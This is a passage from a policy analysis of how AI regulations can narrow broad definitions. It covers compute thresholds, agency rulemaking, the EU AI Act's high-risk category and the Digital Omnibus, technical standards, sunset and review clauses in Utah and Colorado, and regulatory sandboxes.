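David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced the post.

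Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold would cover more companies over time. On the cost projection used above, 10^25 operations cost about $8 million in 2026 and will cost about $3 million in 2029, which many start-ups can afford. But "most of Silicon Valley" is a big exaggeration for the next few years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, compared with 81 above 10^26. Even if the true number is much higher, a few large developers will have made many of those models, and most technology companies never train a large model at all.

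The effect on start-ups also depends on whether compute is the only test. If Congress combined a threshold of 10^25 with California's revenue test, a start-up could train a model using 5 × 10^25 operations and stay out of the heavier tier until its revenue passed $500 million. An established company with a model of the same size would owe the full duties. This would meet most of Sacks's objection while covering many of the efficient models that a 10^26 threshold misses. It would not impose the full duties on a small company with a dangerous model, and Congress would have to decide whether such a company should owe at least the lighter ones.

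Anthropic's motives deserve some suspicion, since a large company can absorb compliance costs that would hurt its smaller rivals. The lower threshold would also bring in Anthropic's own models. The better reason for doubt is that 10^25 would go out of date in the same way as 10^26. With an eight-month halving time, lowering the threshold tenfold would delay that by only a little over two years.

A federal threshold would affect California too. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress chose 10^25, the department would probably have to recommend lowering California's threshold, whatever its own review had found.

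### What an American agency can change, and how fast

A legislature can direct an agency to set the compute threshold instead of writing a number into the statute that the agency can't change. Congress might define a frontier model as one trained with more compute than the Secretary of Commerce specifies by regulation, and say what the Secretary must consider. The Supreme Court accepts such delegations as long as Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

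Words that a statute leaves vague fall between these two cases. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, the 1984 ruling that required federal judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of such words. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive.

The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 has less effect on the compute number, because 10^26 isn't ambiguous and *Chevron* would never have let an agency read it as 10^25. It matters a good deal for distilled and modified models. Suppose Congress copied SB 53's definition and a federal agency announced that the compute used to train the larger model counts towards a distilled model's total. Before 2024, a court would probably have asked only whether that reading was reasonable. It would now ask whether it was the best one, and developers might wait years for the answer. Congress can avoid the problem by expressly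 authorizing the agency to define how to count compute. Courts would then check that the agency had stayed within its authority and explained its decision properly.

Federal rulemaking is slow even when the authority is clear. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final rule. The rule then can't take effect for at least 30 days, or 60 if it is a major rule. The agency can skip some of these steps if it shows good cause, such as an emergency. Commerce took more than ten months just to propose a rule under Biden's order. If a full revision took 18 months, the largest training run would grow about tenfold in that time.

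An agency could avoid repeating the process by adopting a formula. The Internal Revenue Service updates tax brackets this way each year, using an inflation formula set in statute. A formula for the compute threshold could follow the price of computing or published estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Developers could predict the result, but the agency would have to reopen the rule if progress started to come from a source the formula didn't measure.

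*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't control how California's courts read state law. Those courts already used their own judgment while giving some weight to an agency's expertise. The state's rulemaking is also quicker. An agency must allow at least 45 days for comment, and a separate office then has 30 working days to review the regulation. If SB 53 had kept the power to update its definitions, an official with a draft ready in January 2027 could probably have had a new threshold in force by that summer, about half a year before an ordinary bill could take effect.

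## Can technical standards and official guidance narrow a broad category?

Legislators often write a broad category and a general duty into a statute and leave the details to people who know the technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk AI system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but doesn't specify how accurate a tool that sorts job applications must be or how to test it. Engineers on standards committees are supposed to work that out, while officials publish guidance on which products belong in the category. Both groups can revise their work without a new law, so they seem well placed to narrow a broad definition as measurement improves.

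Guidance can narrow who the law covers by explaining that a category excludes certain products. Standards mostly make the duties of covered companies more specific. Under a standard, the maker of the job-application tool might have to test it on a set number of past applications and keep the results. That is easier to follow than a requirement of "appropriate accuracy", but the tool stays in the category.

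Good standards can even strengthen the case for a broad category, because they make compliance cheaper. If compliance costs €200,000 and the harm would be €100 million, covering a system is worthwhile only if the chance that compliance prevents the harm is above 0.2%. If a clear standard halves the cost of compliance, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

A technical standard can determine who is covered by a law if the law ties its scope to a measurement. US transport rules generally treat a liquid as flammable if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, is 60°C or less. The rules also name the standard tests that shippers may use. A more accurate test would change how some liquids are classified, even if the 60°C threshold stayed the same. AI law has nothing like this yet because capability tests are still too unreliable.

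### The EU's high-risk list and its exemption

The AI Act's high-risk category covers uses of AI, and is separate from the rules for systemic-risk models. A system can enter the category in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment before sale, or its use may be listed in Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Examples on the Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers.

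A list of uses catches many trivial tools, since a recruiter might use AI just to tidy up a spreadsheet. Article 6(3) therefore exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
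- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment. A school could use such a tool to check whether a teacher had graded inconsistently.
- It does preparatory work for a later assessment, such as translating the documents.

ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* notes that, as an exception, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. A tool that removes duplicate job applications could therefore be exempt, but one that ranks applicants could not, even if a recruiter made the final choice.

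The exemption is a filter that lets a provider "self-declare" that its system is not high-risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider has to document its assessment and enter the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule the assessment. Self-assessment is quick and cheap, but many companies did nothing when New York's earlier AI rule let them decide whether it applied to them.

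The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made these declarations harder to check. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to enter a short summary of their reasons in the database. An outsider who sees only "narrow procedural task" can't easily tell whether the claim is true.

### Guidance that narrows and guidance that widens

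The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on the high-risk category by February 2, 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). It published a draft on May 19. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the final version was due by the end of the year, but it appears not to have come out by early December.

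The draft narrows the category by giving examples of systems that fall outside it, but widens it elsewhere. It treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A company that sells a chatbot as a tool for "every task in your office" may therefore have sold a high-risk recruitment system. Freshfields adds that when several AI agents work together, only parts that are genuinely separable and purely procedural or preparatory can stay outside the category.

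Guidance only interprets the category, but the Commission can change the category itself through delegated acts. It must review Annex III every year, and it can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. It can also add new conditions to Article 6(3) if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that Annex III covers harmless systems.

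This last power is the closest the high-risk rules come to narrowing through better measurement. If studies showed that a certain kind of scheduling software never affected who got hired, the Commission could exempt all software of that kind. There will be little evidence for a while, though, because the high-risk duties don't yet apply and companies have not had to produce the records that such studies would use.

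### What counts as an "AI system"

These rules apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Almost any software turns inputs into outputs, so how much software the Act covers depends largely on what "infers" means.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that exclude several kinds of software from this definition. One is basic data processing, such as a spreadsheet or a database that sorts customers by purchase date. Another is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's price from the average of past prices. A third is software built on classical heuristics, or handwritten rules of thumb. The guidelines give the example of a chess program that searches possible moves and scores each position using a formula, without learning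 from data. This exclusion covers at least the older versions of the harmless board-game program in Schuett's example.

This is an easy and sensible way to narrow a definition, but it sorts software by technique, and technique is a proxy too. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression, two old statistical methods, among the optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. Banks have long used logistic regression to decide who gets a loan. The passage is unclear, and a court might well read it as exempting only software that speeds up a calculation. But if it does exempt such credit models, someone refused a loan by one would have less protection than someone refused by a neural network, although the harm is the same.

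The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, like its other guidelines on the Act, do not bind any court. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the high-risk guidelines in practice. Authorities will probably follow the guidelines on the definition too.

Suppose a bank relies on the guidelines to decide that its scoring software is not an AI system. A rejected applicant could still ask a national court for the explanation that the Act requires for people affected by high-risk systems, and the court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the applicant won, the rules would normally have covered the bank from the day they first applied, because the Court's interpretations usually apply retroactively. The bank's reliance on the guidelines would probably reduce any fine but would not exempt the software.

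The Commission itself has less freedom to ignore its own guidance. EU courts have held that an institution that publishes rules for its own decisions can't depart from them in an individual case without good reason. This matters more since the Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the only enforcer for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### The late arrival of the standards

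A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company can also choose not to follow the standard and show by other means that it complies.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

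They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came almost 41 months after the request. The other standards were still in development in October.

A standard like EN 18286 has little to do with scope. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which means a company's internal arrangements for controlling and documenting how it develops AI. A provider can use the standard to show that it has met that duty, but not to show that its product isn't high-risk.

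Standards help even less with general-purpose models, because the Commission had not requested any for them by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring the same presumption of compliance as following a standard would. So no standards committee has an official request to design a test that could one day supplement the 10^25 threshold.

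### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The delay was one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. According to its recitals, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The postponement also permanently narrows the category. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling an exam-scoring tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may therefore never have to comply. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by August 2030. Under the original dates, a tool launched in November 2027 would have been covered from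 the start. This narrowing depends only on the date of sale, so it exempts dangerous and harmless systems alike.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit duties for AI in certain products where existing product law protects people at least as well. A company that makes an AI-based medical device already has to manage risks under medical device law. The Commission could exempt it from repeating that work under the AI Act, as long as the overall level of protection did not fall. The device would remain in the high-risk category, and any duties the Commission had not limited would still apply. If the exemption turned out to be a mistake, the Commission could restore the duties without arguing again about whether the device was high-risk.

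The Commission must adopt the first delegated acts under this power by August 2, 2027, but it has no deadline for changing the compute threshold.

The legislature narrowed the category itself for products. According to the recitals, the old definition of a "safety component" was unclear and risked extending high-risk status further than the danger justified. Under the new wording, AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component. Software that assigns lifts to floors to shorten waiting times normally would not be, unless a fault in it could make a lift move with its doors open.

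Two smaller changes remove more products. A product no longer enters the category if it needs an independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Omnibus also moved machinery, including many industrial robots, to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly, so any equivalent duties will have to come from machinery law.

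The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* described the Commission's November 2025 proposal as leaving the categories unchanged, so the Parliament and the Council seem to have added the narrower definition during negotiations, which took less than eight months. In this case the legislature narrowed a category faster than the Commission has used its power over the compute threshold.

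### Did it only buy time?

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo argued that a provider that could not comply for lack of a standard might still lack one when the new deadline arrived. The standards are also supposed to work across very different fields, so one that suits hospitals may be almost useless to schools or the police.

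The criticism is fair for Annex III. The Omnibus did not change the list or the conditions in Article 6(3), so a recruitment tool that was wrongly in the category before July 2026 is still in it. The criticism is less fair for products, where the new definition of a safety component makes a real difference.

Others thought the Omnibus went too far. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* called it a vehicle for deregulation that weakened safeguards before some had started to apply. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that when the Commission first proposed the delay, a researcher at Finance Watch warned that people could be refused loans by biased models without knowing it.

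No company had yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so legislators had no record of which covered systems had caused harm, a weakness both sides can point to. Legislators narrowed the product category because its wording was unclear and its overlap with other laws was expensive. Those are decent reasons, but they have little to do with better measurement.

### Writing an outside standard into American law

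American legislatures and agencies often adopt an outside standard by naming it in a statute or regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. The standard then has the force of law, as if its full text were printed there. A 1995 federal law requires agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical, instead of writing their own.

A federal regulation can incorporate only the edition of a standard that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, so the agency has to amend its rule to adopt a later one. Suppose a standards body revises an AI test every 24 months and the agency takes 18 months to adopt each edition. The law would then contain the current test for only six months out of every 24. The EU has a similar problem, because a revised harmonised standard brings no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites the new edition.

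States differ on whether a law can automatically adopt future versions of a standard. Many state courts have refused to allow it, reasoning that a legislature can't hand its power to a private group that voters don't control. The objection is weaker when the standard comes from a public body or is voluntary. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a possible defence if they find a violation through their own review and substantially comply with the "most recent version" of a risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The terms of the defence therefore change whenever NIST revises the framework, whether the revision makes it better or worse.

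California's SB 53 is looser. It requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but it doesn't name any edition. The requirement therefore also stays current, though it leaves developers a lot of room to choose.

In all these AI examples, the standard affects what a company must do or how it can defend itself. To narrow who is covered, a legislature would have to use a standard the way the transport rules use the flash-point test. It could say that a model is covered if it scores above a certain level on a named test of biological ability. Specifying one edition of the test would keep the law's scope stable, but the test would go out of date. The law could adopt new editions automatically to avoid this, but a committee could then bring a company under the law, or release it, by changing a few questions.

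### Who writes the standards?

The most common complaint is that regulated companies write the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google deeply involved in European AI standards. It described independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded, and warned that permissive standards could seriously weaken the AI Act.

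One reply is that most people who know how to test AI systems work for companies that build them, so a committee without them would write worse standards. Another is that consumers are represented too. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, though their involvement doesn't show how often consumer groups persuade the rest of a committee.

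Outsiders can't easily find out who takes part in writing the standards or what they discuss. Corporate Europe Observatory took this problem to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group complained that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests.

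The European Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), saying that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and that all participants must respect a code of conduct. That is a weak answer to anyone who wants to know who was at the meeting. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more transparent but can't force it to comply.

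Price is another problem. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, sells a draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Ten standards at that price would cost about €1,500, which is trivial for Microsoft and tolerable for most start-ups, but more of an obstacle for a journalist or a job applicant who wants to know what the law requires.

Courts have removed part of this obstacle. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in reading harmonised standards outweighed the commercial reasons for withholding them, so people can ask the Commission for access. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed a non-profit to post standards online for free once agencies had incorporated them into law. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work. If they lost that income, governments or industry would have to replace it, and industry funding would make the complaint about corporate influence more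 serious.

Private bodies write European standards, but the standards are subject to public checks. The Commission has to assess a harmonised standard before citing it, the Parliament and national governments can formally object, and the Court of Justice can interpret it as part of EU law. These checks work reasonably well when a standard sets out companies' duties, because a regulator who finds it too lax still has authority over the companies that followed it. They would work less well when a standard determines which models the law covers. If a lax test took a dangerous model out of the law altogether, its developer might owe no reports, and the regulator could take much longer to notice the mistake.

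A legislature can reduce that risk by having different bodies write the test and set the cut-off. In the flash-point example, a private body wrote the tests but a government department chose the 60°C cut-off. An AI law could let a standards committee decide how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, and have public officials set the score that brings a model under the law.

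## Do sunset and review clauses lead to narrower rules?

The European Commission has not changed its compute threshold, partly because it has no deadline for deciding whether to. A legislature can set a deadline in two ways. A sunset clause makes a law, or part of it, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires an official to reassess the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the official concludes.

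### If nobody acts

Suppose a state's frontier law covers 80 models, a few of them dangerous, and the legislature is deadlocked when the sunset or review date arrives. Under a sunset clause, the law lapses, so developers of harmless models save money, but the dangerous models lose all supervision. Under a review clause, the law still covers all 80. Neither outcome narrows the definition, because someone has to decide which models the law should stop covering.

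The better default depends on what each mistake costs and how often the legislature acts in time. Let r be the probability that the state still needs the law on that date, L the yearly loss if a needed law lapses, and K the yearly cost of keeping an unneeded one. If the legislature acts sensibly with probability s under a sunset and v under a review, the expected yearly losses are

sunset: (1 − s) × r × L

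review: (1 − v) × (1 − r) × K

The threat of expiry should make s higher than v. If, for illustration, s is 0.9, v is 0.3, r is 0.5 and K is $50 million, the loss under the review clause is $17.5 million a year, and the sunset clause does better only if L is below $350 million. L is probably much lower for a law that makes chatbots identify themselves. It could be much higher for a law meant to prevent a biological attack, and then a review clause would be safer even if the legislature usually ignored the review.

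These calculations make sunset clauses look slightly better than they are, because they count only the losses from a lapse. They omit all the unnecessary coverage that remains when a legislature renews a law without reviewing its scope.

A law can lapse even when it has broad support. US security rules for chemical plants, meant to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists, expired in July 2023, and inspectors lost their power to enforce them. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the Senate left for its summer recess.

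*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it expires, if that behaviour never depended on enforcement. A developer that hired a safety team to comply with a frontier AI law might keep the team. But it might also hold back a risky model until the law expired.

### The record of sunset clauses

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Most of these laws set end dates for agencies, such as barber licensing boards, and required staff to review each agency before its date. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a third of the states had since repealed or suspended their programmes. The reviews took a lot of time and money, attracted heavy lobbying and led to fewer closures than people had hoped.

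Texas kept its sunset programme and has used it to abolish or merge more than 90 agencies. But a renewal date can also give a faction leverage. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors, because some politicians wanted to force a special session on unrelated bills. The governor had to call one to save the board.

A more recent study, by Jones and Quandt (2025), compared sunset laws across the states. According to Quandt's summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, sunsets on agencies had the most consistent benefits, though these varied a lot between states. Sunsets on rules helped only when legislators reviewed the rules seriously and the rules actually lapsed unless legislators acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours such reforms, but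 the finding about symbolic deadlines is unfavourable to them. The study measured economic effects, so it can't show whether legislators narrowed rules to exempt harmless cases while still covering dangerous ones.

The theoretical case for sunsets is strongest for new risks. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary laws let legislators decide in stages, using information they lacked at the start, and are especially suitable for newly discovered risks. Gersen also notes that laws that expire unless renewed already make up a large share of Congress's work. Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker propose expiry dates for major statutes to give Congress a reason to update old ones, as described in The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*.

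Kysar disagrees in *Lasting legislation* (2011), arguing that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. American tax law provides plenty of support. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, renewed it more than a dozen times and made it permanent only in 2015. Each renewal gave lobbyists a reason to come back and legislators a chance to ask them for donations.

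Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax but applied too broadly. AI rules do differ from tax rules, but the difference doesn't make sunsets look safer. Companies that benefit from a tax credit lobby to renew it, so it rarely expires. But companies burdened by an AI law would lobby to let it expire, and the people it protects are numerous, unorganised and mostly unaware of the expiry date. The more likely failure is that the law lapses or is weakened when renewed.

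Congress has sometimes narrowed a law at its renewal date. The Patriot Act of 2001 put end dates on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the remaining two allowed the government to demand business records, and an intelligence agency had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline helped, but so did Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier, which revealed the collection to the public when no official review had done so.

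Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) compares the use of temporary laws in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. An ordinary sunset clause sets only an end date. An experimental law also applies to a limited group or area, and the legislature plans from the start to evaluate the results. Ranchordás argues that legislators should use both more often when they regulate new technology. An experimental law seems better suited to narrowing a rule, since officials can compare the companies under the rule with those outside it. The book is mainly a legal comparison and doesn't measure how often either kind of law ended up narrower.

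### Utah's sunset was on the wrong part

The wording of Utah's statutes doesn't support the account of the state's AI Policy Act in Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. *Chatbots in Check* describes the Act as a law that was due to repeal itself in May 2025, until the legislature extended it and narrowed its disclosure duty, which makes it look like a sunset clause that worked.

The original law, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), required people in licensed occupations, from doctors to barbers, to disclose prominently when a client was dealing with generative AI. Many other businesses had to disclose it only if asked. The law also created a state AI office and a scheme for testing AI products. The repeal date, May 1, 2025, applied only to the chapter on the office and the testing scheme, so if the legislature had done nothing, Utah would have lost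 its AI office and kept the broad disclosure duty.

The legislature passed two relevant laws in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) only moved the repeal date to July 1, 2027. *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) moved the date and also narrowed the duty. Licensed professionals now have to volunteer the information only in a "high-risk" interaction, meaning one in which the AI collects sensitive data, such as health or financial data, or gives personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for an important decision. Other businesses have to give it only in response to a "clear and unambiguous request".

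The sunset probably didn't cause this narrowing, because the disclosure duty was not set to expire. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226*, as introduced that February, narrowed the duty without changing the repeal date, and legislators added the extension later. The approaching date may still have helped put AI on the agenda.

Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both the original law and the narrower one, called the first version "a little broad". *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback 'onerous' AI regulation for these businesses* (Sollitt, 2025) reports that he thought it too onerous for salons and barber shops that don't handle sensitive information. The article gives no figures on costs or complaints, and the law had been in force for only nine months. The change is still sensible, since few customers are harmed by not knowing that software booked their appointment. Some barbers may still be covered,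 though, because a booking chatbot that takes card details arguably collects financial data.

The Division of Consumer Protection can add uses to the high-risk category by regulation, but the law gives it no power to remove uses, so any further narrowing depends on the legislature.

The next repeal date has the same flaw. Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists the chapter on the AI office for repeal on July 1, 2027, but not the disclosure duty. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office must report to a legislative committee every year and recommend legislation. If the chapter lapses, the disclosure duty will remain, but the state will lose the office best placed to tell legislators whether that duty is still too broad.

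The lapse would also leave the duty without a definition of "artificial intelligence technology", because Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes that definition from the chapter due to expire. A court could probably work out what the legislature had meant, but a company that wanted to avoid the duty could dispute the term's meaning.

### Europe's review dates

The EU's AI Act relies on reviews. The text adopted in 2024, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of banned practices. The Commission must send its findings to the Parliament and the Council, and publish a broader report by August 2, 2028 and every four years after that.

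The yearly assessment doesn't cover the compute threshold. For Annex III, the Commission must report every four years on whether to extend the existing headings or add new ones, but the article doesn't mention removing any. The Commission can remove uses under other provisions, but the terms of this report favour widening the category.

Because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, a report on August 2, 2028 could draw on only eight months of experience with Annex III systems and none with AI in regulated products, for which the duties start that day. Officials would have to write most of the report before they knew much about how the rules worked.

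The yearly assessments continue only while the Commission has the power to adopt delegated acts under the Act. That power lasts for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

### Was Colorado's narrowing a retreat?

Colorado narrowed its AI law without waiting for a sunset or review, before the law applied to anyone. The law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, required companies to take care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing did not discriminate. Less than a month later, the governor, the attorney general and the law's sponsor promised changes in an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024). They cited businesses' fear that an "overly broad definition of AI" would be prohibitively expensive, and committed to limiting the definition to the riskiest systems.

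A state task force then failed to settle the matter. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* reports that some members wanted a broader definition and others a narrower one. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026.

Federal pressure came later. A Trump executive order criticised Colorado's law, the only state AI law it named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a court had paused enforcement by the end of that month. Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that takes effect in January 2027.

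The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), improves the definition. The 2024 law covered AI that could alter the outcome of an important decision. The new one covers software only if its output actually affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. If a lender's software produces a score that the loan officer never opens, the old law could have applied, but the new one doesn't.

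The new definition is also broader in one respect, because it covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to help make a decision, whether or not it learns from data. A landlord's handwritten formula for ranking tenants could therefore count. The definition can also cover older statistical methods that the EU's guidelines may leave out.

But the legislature also reduced the duties of companies still covered. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law's sponsor called it "more of a notice bill", according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026). People can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and can ask for human review of a decision that went against them.

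None of this narrowing was based on evidence about which companies the law covered needlessly, because the law had never applied and there was no such evidence. The changes to the duties look like a political retreat. The new definition looks more like a fix for hasty drafting, and the state's leaders had promised it well before the federal government intervened.

The new law won't produce much evidence either. The attorney general may clarify "materially influence", the key phrase in the definition, by issuing examples and "objective indicators", but the law sets no deadline for reviewing it. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement and on how often companies received 60 days to fix a violation. Both the reporting requirement and the 60-day period end on January 1, 2030, so legislators will receive only two reports. Because the reports will count cases,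 legislators won't learn from them how many harmless systems the law covers. For the law's first year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and the equivalent of two-fifths of one employee.

### Letting only the number expire

A legislature could keep a law's duties from lapsing by putting the end date on the compute threshold instead of the whole law. The statute might set the threshold at 10^26 operations until January 1, 2029, and after that use a number an agency has chosen by regulation. If the agency hasn't chosen one, a fallback number written in the statute would apply.

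California's vetoed SB 1047 would have worked roughly like this, except that its original compute threshold would have stayed in force if the state agency had not set a new one. Since no one would have been worse off than before if the agency missed the deadline, the arrangement was little more than a review clause.

A fallback of 10^27 would reward developers for delay, since they could escape the law by keeping the agency busy with objections. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, and a fallback of 10^25 would give them a reason to hand over evidence that the models are harmless. Contract lawyers call this a penalty default, a rule deliberately unfavourable to the side that knows more, so that it has a reason to share what it knows.

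The penalty need not be severe. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower fallback would cover 84 more models at the end of 2028. If the duties cost $500,000 per model, missing the date would cost developers $42 million in total, which is enough for them to take seriously without doing much damage to the industry.

The main danger is that an agency wanting a broader law could get one by doing nothing. The statute should therefore let developers ask a court to order the agency to decide once the deadline has passed. The fallback would also need updating at each renewal.

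### What a review needs

Officials can learn little from a review if they start collecting data only when it begins. From the day the law takes effect, they need to record each covered model's training compute, test results and incidents, along with what compliance cost its developer. They also need some information about models just below the threshold. Without it, they may discover that the law is too broad but not that it is too narrow.

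The law should name someone who can act on a review's findings. California's yearly review can only produce recommendations. A regulator allowed to change the threshold, within limits set by the legislature, could act on its own review.

Both the report and the decision should have deadlines, and it would be better to count them from the day the duties start than to fix calendar dates. If Article 112 had required a report two years after the high-risk duties first applied, postponing the duties would have postponed the report too, and the Commission would have had two years of records to use.

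The decision-maker should also have to publish reasons, even for leaving the definition unchanged. An official who keeps a threshold of 10^26 would have to explain why models just above it still need supervision and those just below it don't. If the explanation ignored the data, developers or the public could challenge it in court.

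## Do regulatory sandboxes produce the evidence for narrowing?

The EU has no record yet of which high-risk systems cause harm, because companies don't have to comply with its high-risk rules until December 2027. A regulatory sandbox can collect such evidence sooner. Firms test products on real users for a limited time, under official supervision and with relaxed rules or special guidance. If a type of product proves harmless in trials, officials have grounds to exclude it from a broad definition. Sandboxes have clearly helped the firms that take part, but they have a much weaker record of changing general rules.

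### From one trial to a general rule

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since introduced their own. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA's sandbox works. Firms apply, and the FCA selects those with a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers and needs the regulator's help. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains the rules. The firm then offers its product to a limited number of customers under a restricted authorisation and reports regularly to the FCA. After six months it submits a final report and leaves the sandbox, often to apply for a permanent authorisation.

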